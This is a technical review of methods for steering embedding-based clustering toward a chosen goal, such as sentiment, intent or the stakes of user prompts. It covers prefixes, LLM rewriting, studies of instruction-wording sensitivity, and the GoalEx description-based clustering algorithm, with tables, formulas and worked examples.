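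The programming questions come from *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024), a benchmark for coding assistants built from StackOverflow and related sites. The programming language labels come from the sites' tags, and GPT-4 Turbo assigned the question types. "How does the yield keyword work in Python?" is conceptual, "How can I reverse a string in JavaScript?" is about implementation, and "Why am I getting a syntax error in this code?" is about debugging. Shah and colleagues call these types suggestive, so they are a rougher standard than careful human labels would be.

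Even so, question intent is closer to the decision a user faces than sentiment or speech type is. Someone with a conceptual question wants to understand something and may not act on the answer yet. Someone who asks how to implement a feature is about to write code, and someone who is debugging has code that already fails. The pupil and the parent who ask about paracetamol differ in a similar way. But intent leaves out whom a mistake would affect and how badly, since a student's exercise and a hospital's payroll program can both need debugging.

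Speech type is the part a comment plays in a conversation. For the Reddit collection, Zhang, Culbertson and Paritosh had three paid annotators label each comment (*Characterizing Online Discussion Using Coarse Discourse Sequences*, 2017). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.645 overall. It was 0.823 for questions but only 0.343 for humour and 0.330 for negative reactions. Zhang and colleagues noticed that jokes and sarcasm were often not obvious without the context. Most of the types also depend on an earlier comment. For example, a comment can only be labelled an agreement if it agrees with a previous one. The prompts in the clustering experiment refer to a single comment, so the models apparently had to guess its role without seeing the conversation.

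### Five ways to prepare a text

The main embedding model was NV-Embed, an instruction-taking model built from a language model, which *NV-Embed* (2024) introduced. Pang-Naylor and colleagues prepared the texts for it in five ways. These are their examples for customer support, with sentiment as the goal:

| Strategy | What the embedding model receives |
|---|---|
| No steering | The message alone, such as "There's a bloody issue with my damn account" |
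| Prefix | "Identify the sentiment of this customer support inquiry", then the message |
| Prefix with labels | "Identify the sentiment (rude or polite) of this customer support inquiry", then the message |
| Keep relevant text | "bloody damn", after GPT-4.1-mini keeps only the text related to sentiment |
| Remove subject text | "bloody damn", after GPT-4.1-mini removes the text related to the topic |

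*Enhancing Embedding Performance through Large Language Model-based Text Enrichment and Rewriting* (2024) describes an earlier use of rewriting before embedding, in which ChatGPT 3.5 enriched texts to raise an embedding model's scores on standard classification and clustering tasks. Each of those tasks has one set of correct labels. Pang-Naylor and colleagues instead used rewriting to switch from one valid grouping of the same texts to another.

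They added two methods for comparison. In keyphrase expansion, a language model expands each text with phrases that suit the goal. In direct classification, a language model receives the list of labels and picks one for each text, without clustering. They treated direct classification as an upper bound, because an analyst exploring a collection wouldn't have the list.

The clustering methods ran k-means ten times from different random starts. The scores below are mean V-measures. The steering and keyphrase rows all use the second label as the goal, while direct classification used a separate prompt for each set of labels.

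| Strategy | Topic | Sentiment | Language | Intent | Subreddit | Speech type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Prefix | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Prefix with labels | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Keep relevant text | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Remove subject text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
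| Keyphrase expansion | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Direct classification | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The paper's running text gives 0.94 on customer support and 0.20 on Reddit for keeping relevant text, but its main table and appendix both give 0.98 and 0.13.

### Without steering, the groups follow subject

In all three collections, the unsteered clusters matched the subject labels far better than the second set of labels. Two other embedding models, SBERT and Multilingual-E5, gave the same pattern, with scores between 0.39 and 0.98 for subject and at most 0.06 for the second label. Clusters based on TF-IDF, a weighted count of the words in each text, also matched subject better on customer support and StackOverflow, but on Reddit they barely matched either set of labels.

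Asking NV-Embed for the subject in a prefix changed little. Agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for topic, stayed at 0.83 for programming language and rose from 0.49 to 0.52 for subreddit. Even without the prefix, the model behaves much as if it had been asked to group by subject. This may be related to its recommended use. In *Best instructions for clustering and semantic similarity*, rmilliere, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes the NV-Embed paper's clustering instruction, which is to identify the topic or theme of the texts.

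But the same tendency appears in models that take no instructions. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings of writing style, describes ordinary semantic embeddings as optimised to cluster documents by topic. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) offers a theoretical argument. It assumes that every document is a mixture of topics and that each topic makes certain words more likely. Each topic then has a centre in the embedding space, and a document's embedding is a weighted average of those centres, even though the model never learned what the topics were. Two prompts with the same mixture of topics would therefore have the same embedding, whatever their stakes. Real texts don't come entirely from topics, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't rule out other information in an embedding.

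Embeddings can contain almost complete information about a property without clustering by it. Luo and Chatziafratis tested this on news articles with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the embeddings. The probe identified an article's country with 94 to 96% accuracy. When they reweighted the words of each article according to the question about place, the probe's accuracy changed by less than a point, but the V-measure for place rose by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. So even if an analyst finds no agreement between clusters and stakes, the embeddings may still contain information about stakes.

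### Where steering worked

Sentiment was the clearest success. A short prefix raised agreement from 0.00 to 0.73, and keeping only the relevant text raised it to 0.98. Direct classification reached 0.92, so it is a useful reference point but not an upper bound.

The prefix's results depended a good deal on the embedding model. With Multilingual-E5, the prefix reached only 0.34 for sentiment, while keeping relevant text still reached 0.95. Rewriting can also work with models that were never trained to take instructions. The sentiment prefix did nothing for SBERT or TF-IDF, but keeping relevant text brought them to 0.58 and 0.20. Rewriting takes one call to a language model for every text and every goal. At the rates that Pang-Naylor and colleagues list for GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting 100,000 prompts would cost about 22 dollars, assuming 200 tokens in and 20 out per prompt.

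On Reddit, the prefix raised agreement with speech type from 0.06 to 0.22. This is well below the results for sentiment, but it matches the score of a language model that was given the full list of labels and classified the comments directly. The annotators often disagreed and the earlier comments are missing, so a much higher score may not be possible.

The results suggest that a prefix can work without the names of the groups, and may work considerably better with them. Pang-Naylor and colleagues conclude that an analyst doesn't need to name the groups in the prefix, because doing so made no useful difference on StackOverflow or Reddit. That would help anyone exploring unfamiliar prompts, but those two collections are weak evidence for it. On StackOverflow the prefix failed with or without the names, and on Reddit the prefix without them already matched direct classification. On customer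 support, where there was room to improve, adding the names raised the score from 0.73 to 0.95.

### What happens to the subject grouping

When steering succeeded, agreement with subject fell from 0.81 to 0.04 on customer support and from 0.49 to 0.06 on Reddit after a prefix was added. Pang-Naylor and colleagues call this a trade-off. It is unavoidable when the labels are independent, as subject and stakes are in the table of eight prompts.

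The reverse doesn't hold, because clusters can follow the subject less without following the intended property any better. With Multilingual-E5, adding the labels to the sentiment prefix lowered agreement with topic from 0.36 to 0.09 but left agreement with sentiment at 0.34. On StackOverflow, a prefix about intent lowered NV-Embed's agreement with programming language from 0.83 to 0.72 but raised its agreement with intent by only 0.02. In such cases the clusters have started to follow something that nobody labelled. An analyst without stakes labels might see medicine and travel mixed in every cluster and wrongly conclude that the prompts are now grouped by stakes.

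### Why intent resisted the prefix

Chance alone would give a V-measure of roughly 0.005 for 414 questions in three clusters, so the prefix's 0.04 for intent is a real effect but far too small to be useful. Pang-Naylor and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because signs of the programming language are everywhere in a StackOverflow post and because intent is harder to detect than tone. Code, function names and error messages all indicate the language, while the intent may depend on one short sentence or on no particular sentence at all. In terms of the earlier toy example, a is large, b is small, and the prefix would have to reduce the influence of nearly every word.

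Keeping only relevant text didn't help either. The scores stayed at 0.83 for language and 0.02 for intent. GPT-4.1-mini probably kept most of the technical terms, because the prompt asked for text "essential to the general intent of the user's question" and a programmer can hardly explain a problem without mentioning the code.

Removing the subject raised agreement with intent to 0.29 and lowered agreement with language to 0.27. The share of questions that had their cluster's most common intent rose from 53% to 74%, compared with 81% for direct classification. With Multilingual-E5, the V-measure for intent was higher, at 0.37. Removing the subject was the only strategy that made a substantial difference on StackOverflow, and the researchers attribute its success to explicitly removing a very prominent subject.

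That explanation is plausible, but the prompt did more than remove the subject. It asked for a one-sentence summary without details, and its example turned a request for help with a Python script into "The user needs help debugging code", which contains one of the three intent labels. The prompt for keeping relevant text didn't ask for a summary and had no example, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal. On customer support and Reddit, where the examples for the two kinds of rewriting end in the same output, removal had no advantage over keeping relevant text, scoring 0.70 against 0.98 for sentiment and 0.12 against 0.13 for speech type.

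The TF-IDF result also suggests that much of the improvement came from the summaries. TF-IDF relies on simple word counts, yet it reached 0.25 for intent after the subject was removed, up from 0.02 and not far below NV-Embed's 0.29. GPT-4.1-mini had therefore probably written the intent into many of the summaries, in words such as "debugging". SBERT fits this explanation less well, since it reached only 0.06 on the same summaries.

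However, stating the intent wasn't enough by itself. The prompt for keyphrase expansion also had an example that produced the word "debugging", and keyphrase expansion scored 0.02. Keyphrases are added to the text, so its technical content remains, whereas the summary replaces the text. It probably mattered both that the language model put the intent into plain words and that the summary kept little else to outweigh them.

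### When the stakes depend on the subject

An analyst who wants to group programming questions by intent can delete the name of the language, because a request for debugging has the same intent in Python or JavaScript. Grouping by stakes often requires the subject, because it determines how bad a mistake would be. The earlier prompt "The wild mushrooms I picked have white gills. Can I fry them for dinner?" has higher stakes than "The carrots I picked have green tops. Can I fry them for dinner?", because some deadly mushrooms have white gills and the carrots are harmless. A summary that hides the subject might read "The user asks whether they can cook something they picked" for both prompts, which would remove the difference in stakes.

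The same kind of rewriting could work very well on the two mushroom prompts from the table of eight. It would turn the pub quiz prompt into something like "The user wants a fact for a quiz", which is easy to separate from a question about dinner. An analyst who checked the method only on pairs like this would miss the problem with the carrots.

It would be better for the language model to assess the possible harm first and then remove the subject. The mushroom prompt might then become "A mistake could poison the user" and the carrot prompt "A mistake would do the user little harm". Pang-Naylor and colleagues mention severity as a property an analyst might keep, but they did not test it. Changing the topic in their prompts for keeping relevant text would not be enough, because those prompts are mostly for selecting words already in the text. The mushroom prompt doesn't mention the danger,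 so the model would have to add it.

Another option is to leave the subject in and reduce its influence. *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026) presents a system for visual maps of text collections in which the analyst groups a few example documents. The system describes the intended meaning of these groups in words, extends it to related documents and blends it into their embeddings, with a strength the analyst can adjust. To group by stakes, the analyst could put the mushrooms and the expiring passport in one group and the pub quiz and the novel in the other. It is unclear whether the system would pick up the stakes from these examples or some simpler difference, such as the mention of a quiz.

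### How far the results carry over

Pang-Naylor and colleagues set k to the true number of labels for the property they wanted, which an analyst with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know. For sentiment, k-means therefore only had to find two groups. With 20 clusters, it would have had to divide the rude and polite messages further, and might well have divided them by topic again. Each cluster could still be uniformly rude or polite, but the analyst would see a set of small topics within each tone.

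The best scores also come from the property that is easiest to see. The words "bloody damn" are enough to identify a rude message even when everything else is removed, but the parent's question about paracetamol has no words that mark its stakes so plainly. Intent is a better guide to how well an instruction would group prompts by stakes, and the best steered score for intent was 0.29, with NV-Embed. Even that score may be slightly too high, because GPT-4 Turbo assigned the intent labels and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the summaries, and two models from the same company may share assumptions about what counts as debugging.

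Finally, the researchers report only one wording for each combination of strategy and goal, and small differences in wording may matter a lot. The two rewriting prompts for sentiment contained the same example, reduced to the same two words. With GPT-4.1-mini, the instruction to keep the sentiment scored 0.98, and the instruction to remove the topic scored 0.70.

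## Two 2026 studies of how much an instruction's wording matters

When a prefix about intent fails, as it did on StackOverflow, testing only one wording can't show whether the model is unable to group by intent or would have done so with a different wording. Two studies from 2026 varied the instruction and kept the texts, models and labels the same.

### About forty ways to ask for the same thing

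Benchmarks usually score an embedding model with one instruction per task, which the benchmark's organisers or the model's developers choose. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how much the scores depend on that choice by having a language model write alternative instructions. They began with 15 instructions for each of 11 English datasets and used about 40 in a revised version. The first 15 averaged about five words, and they checked by hand that all were natural and relevant to the task. They tested six embedding models: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, KaLM, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and three sizes of BGE.

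They measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For example, a mean score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a coefficient of 5%. Each model's median coefficient across tasks was between 2 and 6%, so the wording made a modest difference on a typical task. But the BGE models reached 30 to 45% on individual tasks. In a test of finding arguments on controversial questions, the smallest BGE model scored 0.576 with its default instruction and 0.009 with another, though both asked for relevant arguments.

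Differences like these can reorder a leaderboard. With default instructions, KaLM and Qwen3 took the first two places and the smallest BGE came last. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best instruction on every task and the others their worst, any of the six could come first, including the smallest BGE. When the others kept their default instructions, the largest BGE rose from fifth place to third by using its best ones. Most models' published scores were higher than their median across instructions, which suggests that developers tend to report scores from a favourable instruction.

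Two of the datasets test clustering. One contains titles and abstracts of medical papers from the site medRxiv, and the other contains titles of posts from StackExchange forums. The table gives the lowest and highest V-measure among the default and the first 15 instructions:

| Model | Medical papers | Forum titles |
|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 0.354 to 0.456 | 0.556 to 0.778 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.370 to 0.422 | 0.565 to 0.712 |
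| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.360 to 0.396 | 0.600 to 0.672 |
| BGE, large | 0.358 to 0.367 | 0.540 to 0.594 |
| BGE, base | 0.363 to 0.371 | 0.535 to 0.573 |
| BGE, small | 0.359 to 0.367 | 0.517 to 0.573 |

KaLM's highest and lowest scores on the forum titles differ by 0.22, as much as the best steered score for speech type in the Reddit experiment. Its lowest score on both collections came from "Group similar texts:", which doesn't name a property to group by. Its highest score on the forum titles came from "Cluster these StackExchange titles:", and its highest on the medical papers came from the default instruction to identify the papers' main category. Some of the spread therefore comes from how much information the instruction contains, as well as from its wording.

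A wording that works for one model may not work for another. On the forum titles, the instruction to identify the topic or theme of the posts produced Qwen3's best score but multilingual-e5-large-instruct's worst.

The BGE models' scores varied little on the medical papers. On the forum titles, their lowest scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.50 with the larger set of instructions. This may be because forum titles, like many user prompts, are short, so a prefix makes up more of the input.

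However, if a model was trained without instructions, an instruction's wording can change its clusters without steering them towards the goal. Luo and Chatziafratis added a question about emotion or intent to the input of the largest BGE and three other such models. The models followed the question in about half of the triplets, no more often than if they had ignored it.

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) embedded pairs of a search query and a document with INSTRUCTOR under several instructions, clustered each set of embeddings, and kept the instruction whose clusters agreed best with human judgements of relevance. This is a sensible way for an analyst with some labels to choose a wording, but the best score overstates what an average wording would achieve. If the scores of 40 wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03,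 the best will typically be about 0.065 above the mean. The analyst should choose the wording on one part of the collection and score it on the rest.

### Instructions that have nothing to do with the task

The first study used only instructions that were at least reasonable, but *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) also included some that weren't. It tested eight embedding models on two retrieval tasks, in which the model has to place a query closer to its correct target than to any other candidate. In ARC-Challenge, the query is a science question and the target is its answer. In Tatoeba, the query is an English sentence and the target is its translation into one of eight languages. Only the query received an instruction.

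The researchers used 47 instructions for the science questions and 51 for the translations. Some suited the task, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question." Others were meant for different tasks, such as "Group documents related to the same topic." Three were meaningless strings, including "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm".

Seven of the 47 instructions were relevant to the science questions. These seven took four of the top seven places for one model, three for four models, two for one model and one for two models. They would have taken all seven places for every model if relevance determined the score, and about one on average if the order were random. A string of random keystrokes was among the top instructions for Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models on this task.

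Still, for seven of the eight models, the relevant instructions as a group scored significantly higher than the others. But irrelevant instructions often scored just as high, so a high score alone couldn't show that a model had followed its instruction.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result with older models. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) wrote five templates for each of four tasks: detecting toxicity, sentiment, topic and whether one sentence follows from another. They added five lists of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and a version without any instruction, for a total of 26 templates. They applied the templates to eight datasets, embedded the resulting texts with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the embeddings.

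Relevant templates brought no consistent benefit. In one setting with BERT, the probe classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.14% accuracy without an instruction, 87.52% with the sentiment templates and 87.43% with random words. For toxic comments, RoBERTa did slightly better with random words than with the toxicity templates, and GPT-2 did worse with every kind of template than with none.

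A probe can find information that has no influence on the clusters, so these results alone are weak evidence about clustering. But Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also divided the embeddings into clusters at every level of detail and measured how well the clusters predicted the labels. Again, relevance had no consistent effect, though the sentiment templates did slightly better on the film reviews. A small improvement after adding a goal may therefore have nothing to do with the goal's meaning. The three models are small and weren't trained to follow instructions, so steering might still work with newer ones.

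### How far a text moves, and in which direction

To see what an instruction does to an embedding, Myntti and colleagues used three measures. Let e(Q) be the embedding of a query, e(PQ) its embedding with the instruction P in front, and e(A) the embedding of the correct target. For one query,

$$\text{displacement} = 1-\cos\big(e(PQ),\,e(Q)\big)$$

$$\text{similarity improvement} = \cos\big(e(PQ),\,e(A)\big)-\cos\big(e(Q),\,e(A)\big)$$

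$$\text{angulation} = \cos\big(e(PQ)-e(Q),\ e(A)-e(Q)\big)$$

and the researchers average each measure over all queries. Displacement is how far the instruction moves the query, in any direction. Similarity improvement is how much closer the query gets to its target. Angulation compares the direction of the movement with the direction of the target: 1 means straight towards it, 0 means at a right angle and −1 means directly away.

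Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers and lie on a circle with a radius of 1. The question is at 0° and its answer is at 60°. Three instructions move the question to different places:

| Question moves to | Displacement | Similarity improvement | Angulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.143 | 0.906 |
| 30° | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.966 |
| −30° | 0.134 | −0.500 | −0.707 |

The instructions in the last two rows have the same displacement, although one brings the question closer to the answer and the other takes it further away. The instruction in the first row moves the question in nearly the right direction, but hardly at all.

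On the science questions, the instructions that scored highest were mostly those that moved the query very little. The rank correlation between displacement and score was between −0.59 and −0.85 for seven of the eight models. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, most of the relevant instructions made the question less similar to its answer. That doesn't necessarily lower the score, because similarity to the wrong answers can fall as well. If a question is already closer to its own answer than to any other, an instruction can score well by leaving it roughly where it is. This may explain how random keystrokes ranked at the top.

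The relevant instructions worked more as intended on the translations. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, they moved the sentences more in the direction of the translation, and angulation and score together separated the relevant instructions almost perfectly from the irrelevant ones. Myntti and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of tasks shows models more varied wrong answers for translation, which makes them more sensitive to the requested language.

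### Paraphrases as distractors

In the standard test, the wrong candidates are answers to other questions, so a model can succeed by finding the text closest in meaning to the query. To make that strategy fail, Myntti and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase every query and added the paraphrases to the candidates as distractors, which are very close to the queries in meaning but don't answer them.

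If the paraphrase in the circle example is at −10°, the question has to move past 25° before it is closer to the answer than to the paraphrase. The instruction that moves it to 30° succeeds, but the one that moves it to 10° fails, despite its high angulation.

The score is recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest candidate is the correct target. On the science questions, the models' best scores across all instructions ranged from 1.9% to 21.4% without distractors and from 0.1% to 6.2% with them. On the translations, adding distractors lowered six models' scores from 72.5–99.8% to 25–67.1%. The other two, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and Microsoft's Harrier, kept more than 95%. So some embedding models respond strongly enough to an instruction to find the correct target among distractors, at least when the instruction asks for a translation.

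The researchers then trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to resist the distractors, using the same queries with two kinds of instruction. When the instruction asked for an answer, the answer was the correct target and the paraphrase could appear among the wrong ones. These roles were reversed when the instruction asked for an equivalent question. They did the same with sentences, translations and paraphrases. INSTRUCTOR's training never required the model to switch targets for the same text when the instruction changed.

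Recall@1 before and after training, on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and on the translations, was as follows:

| Test | No distractors | Random queries added | Paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, before | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.014 |
| Questions, after | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.470 |
| Translations, before | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.102 |
| Translations, after | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.569 |

Before training, the model could answer most of the questions, but it nearly always chose a paraphrase instead when one was available. Adding random queries did little damage, so the larger number of candidates alone wasn't the cause. Training with the paraphrases as wrong answers greatly reduced the problem and hardly lowered the ordinary scores. Training on the same data without them brought no improvement on this test, so the paraphrases made the difference. But the improvement hardly transferred to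 harder material. On the science questions with paraphrases, training on Wikipedia questions raised the model's score only from 0.000 to 0.003.

### When every text receives the instruction

Myntti and colleagues list clustering among the tasks they left out, and their measures need care when applied to it. In retrieval, an instruction can change which candidate is nearest because it moves the query but not the candidates. All the texts receive the instruction in clustering, and a shift they all share does not change the clusters.

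Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested a shift of this kind by embedding the instruction and the text separately and averaging the two embeddings, so the instruction couldn't affect how the model processed the text. With one version of BERT, the probe scored between 60.47 and 60.49 on the toxic comments, whether the instruction was relevant, irrelevant, random or absent.

In clustering, displacement can therefore be large while the groups stay the same. Similarity improvement and angulation can't be computed directly, because a prompt has no single correct target. An analyst can instead compute the V-measure between the clusterings made with and without the goal, using one in place of the labels. A value close to 1 means that the goal barely changed the groups, however far the embeddings moved.

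Ordinary meaning does still compete with the instruction when prompts are clustered. If the goal is to group by stakes, the pupil's question about paracetamol is like a paraphrase in the retrieval test, because it is very close in meaning to the parent's question but wrong according to the goal. A large collection of prompts already contains such distractors, since it has many prompts on each subject with different stakes. Grouping by stakes is thus more like the test with paraphrases than the standard one. The two clustering datasets in the first study are closer to the standard test, since their labels are medical fields and forums. Their spread of scores measures how much wording matters when the goal matches the way embeddings already group text, and it could be quite different for stakes.

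### Several wordings and a meaningless goal

Anyone who steers a clustering with an instruction should therefore write several wordings before looking at any scores, try them all, and report every result. To group prompts by stakes, the wordings might include "How serious would a mistake be?" and "Group these prompts by how much harm a wrong answer could do." Kostiuk and Enevoldsen leave open how many wordings are enough in practice, but even five would show whether a result depends on one lucky wording.

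The analyst also needs a meaningless goal as a control, such as a list of random words about as long as the real goal and in the same template, to measure how much the clusters change just because every prompt now begins with extra text. The incorrect instructions in InBedder's tests serve a different purpose, because they name a real property and may shift the clusters towards it.

With five wordings of the real goal and five meaningless goals, the analyst can compare the two sets of scores. If meaning made no difference and every ordering of the ten scores were equally likely, all five real wordings would score higher than all five meaningless goals only once in 252 cases. Without stakes labels, the analyst can still check whether clusters from the real wordings agree more with each other than with clusters from the meaningless goals. If they do, the wordings' shared meaning affects the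 groups, but the groups might still follow something other than stakes, such as whether a prompt mentions a child.

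## GoalEx: clusters built from written descriptions

After an instruction has changed an embedding, the analyst still has to work out what the texts in each new cluster have in common. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) instead starts by having a language model write descriptions of possible groups, such as "has a positive sentiment". A text can join a group only if the description is true of it. The analyst can read the descriptions to check whether they suit the goal.

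GoalEx, short for goal-driven clustering with explanations, is the name of the task, and later work also uses it for the algorithm introduced with the task. The analyst supplies the texts, a goal and the number of clusters, K. The output is K descriptions, each with the texts it is true of. Each description must be true or false of a single text, so "is about sports" would work but "covers the most common subject" would not.

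Wang and colleagues wanted each description to relate to the goal and to be accurate, meaning true of the texts in its cluster and false of other texts. They also wanted the clusters to cover most of the collection with little overlap. Their algorithm has one stage for each requirement.

### Propose, assign, select

The proposer is a language model prompted with the goal, a random sample of the texts and a request for typically eight descriptions. The prompt also includes an example in which the goal is to group questions by function and the answers include "is a rhetorical question" and "is meant for greetings". The researchers repeat the request with different samples until they have 30 to 50 candidate descriptions.

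Another model, the assigner, then checks every text against every candidate description, one pair at a time. It outputs yes or no, and is instructed to output no when uncertain. The results fill a table A, in which A_xj is 1 if description j is true of text x and 0 if it isn't. This takes a lot of computation for a large collection, since 30 candidates and 100,000 prompts require three million checks.

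The last stage selects K of the candidates. Let s_j be 1 if the algorithm selects description j and 0 otherwise, and let m_x be the number of selected descriptions that are true of text x. The algorithm looks for the selection with the lowest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_x\Big(\underbrace{\max(0,\,1-m_x)}_{\text{miss}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\max(0,\,m_x-1)}_{\text{overlap}}\Big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad m_x=\sum_j A_{xj}s_j \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j s_j=K$$

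A text that no selected description covers adds 1 to the loss, and a text in more than one cluster adds λ for each extra cluster. Wang and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.5, so an uncovered text adds twice as much to the loss as one extra cluster does.

There are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 of 30 descriptions. To avoid trying them all, the researchers write the task as an integer linear program, a type of problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints for which good solvers exist. They give each text a variable a_x that must be at least 1 − m_x and at least λ(m_x − 1), and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. At the minimum, each a_x equals the larger of its two limits, which is the loss for that text.

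After one round, the researchers give any texts that match none of the candidates to the proposer as new samples, and they run five rounds in all. If each text must belong to exactly one cluster, a language model reads the selected descriptions and picks the one that fits best. For example, a news item about a new American embassy on an empty lot in Germany matches both "is related to real estate development" and "is related to international politics", but the second fits better.

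The analyst doesn't have to know K in advance. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a penalty of 10 for every selected description. On *New York Times* articles spanning nine topics, the algorithm selected seven descriptions, which captured the topics almost as well as nine had.

### The selection step never checks the goal

Four invented prompts show how the selection works. Two are about medicine and two about travel, and in each pair only one could lead to an injury.

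| Prompt | A mistake could injure someone | A mistake costs only time | Is about medicine | Is about travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What paracetamol dose can I give my feverish toddler tonight? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Can I drive over the mountain pass tonight without snow chains? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Should I bring my old glasses to the eye test? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Does the 9.10 train to Oxford stop at Reading? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

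The goal is to group the prompts by how much harm a wrong answer could do, with K = 2 and λ = 0.5. Suppose at first that the proposer has written only the descriptions about injury, time and medicine. The injury and time descriptions cover every prompt exactly once, so their loss is 0. With injury and medicine, prompt 1 would be in both clusters, which adds 0.5, and prompt 4 would be in neither, which adds 1, so the loss would be 1.5. Time and medicine also have a loss of 1.5, because they overlap on prompt 3 and miss prompt 2. The algorithm therefore selects injury and time, as the analyst wanted.

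If "is about travel" is added to the candidates, the medicine and travel descriptions also cover every prompt exactly once, so their loss is 0 as well. The algorithm then has no basis for choosing between grouping the prompts by stakes and grouping them by subject.

The tie arises because the goal does not appear in the loss, the assigner's prompt, or the prompt that picks a single cluster for each text. Only the proposer's prompt includes the goal, so if the proposer generates a good set of subject descriptions, no later step will reject them. A low loss shows that the descriptions cover the texts, but not that they follow the goal.

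A single wrong answer from the assigner could break the tie in favour of grouping by subject. If the assigner were unsure whether driving without snow chains could injure someone, it would answer no, as instructed. The descriptions about injury and time would then miss prompt 2 and receive a penalty of 1, while those about medicine and travel would still have a penalty of 0. Any description that is hard to check can miss prompts in this way.

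The assigner missed many texts even when the descriptions were simple. Wang and colleagues tested it with the correct descriptions on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. It recognised 99% of the articles about athletes but only 26% of those about artists, with an average of 61% across the categories. It rarely matched an article to a wrong description. Deciding whether a mistake could injure someone is probably harder than recognising an article about an artist, so descriptions of stakes might leave even more texts unmatched.

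The loss also allows some useless groupings. "Is a question" is true of all four prompts and "is about gardening" of none, so together they have a loss of 0. And the loss gives little weight to rare cases. If 100 of 10,000 prompts could lead to an injury, leaving them all out adds 100 to the loss, whereas a description that misses 5% of the harmless prompts adds 495. Wang and colleagues name small clusters as something to improve. They tested a milder imbalance by shrinking some DBpedia categories to a half or a quarter of their size. GoalEx's score fell by 8 to 12 points, no worse than INSTRUCTOR's drop of 10 to 14.

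The selection step still improves the clustering. Setting λ to 0, which removes the penalty for overlaps, lowered the score for news topics from 70 to 57. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler method in which a language model just writes K descriptions after reading some of the texts. It scored 0.27 on average across five collections with topic labels, compared with 0.62 for GoalEx.

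An analyst could bring the goal into the selection by rating each candidate's relevance r_j from 0 to 1 and adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}'(s)=\mathcal{L}(s)+\mu\sum_j s_j(1-r_j)$$

If μ is 1 and relevance is 1 for injury and time but 0 for medicine and travel, the subject grouping in the example would have a penalty of 2 and the stakes grouping a penalty of 0. The new term is linear, so the same solver could handle it, though μ would have to grow with the size of the collection. A person could rate the relevance of 30 descriptions in a few minutes. *Human-Centric Topic Modeling with Goal-Prompted Contrastive Learning and Optimal Transport* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures relevance to the goal separately from how coherent and varied the groups are, which would at least make a failure of this kind visible.

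### A collection that crosses topic, style and language

To test whether GoalEx follows different goals, Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 texts that can be grouped in three ways:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Topic | Sports that improve health, a new anime, a technology company's research paper, productivity |
| Style | Twitter, screenplay, rap, poem |
| Language | English, French, German, Spanish |

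GPT-4 wrote 40 short English news summaries on each topic. For each of the 64 combinations of topic, style and language, the researchers drew 16 summaries on that topic, and Claude 1.3 rewrote them in that style and language. Each topic has 256 texts based on 40 summaries, so the same news appears about six times, mostly in different styles and languages. This makes the test hard for a method that relies on general similarity of meaning, because the texts closest in meaning often belong in different groups.

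The score is the macro F1. The researchers first match each cluster with one of the correct groups so that the total overlap is as large as possible. For each match they take the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the cluster that belongs to the correct group and the share of the correct group that is in the cluster. They then average over the groups and multiply by 100. They also tested the methods on the *New York Times* articles, by topic and by place. The results are averages of three runs:

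| Method | Topic | Language | Style | News by topic | News by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | 27 | 27 | 27 | 14 | 13 |
| LDA | 28 | 83 | 25 | 51 | 40 |
| E5 with k-means | 96 | 27 | 27 | 67 | 55 |
| INSTRUCTOR with k-means | 77 | 25 | 25 | 69 | 54 |
| GoalEx | 98 | 97 | 31 | 70 | 76 |
| GoalEx with stronger models | not tested | not tested | 45 | not tested | not tested |

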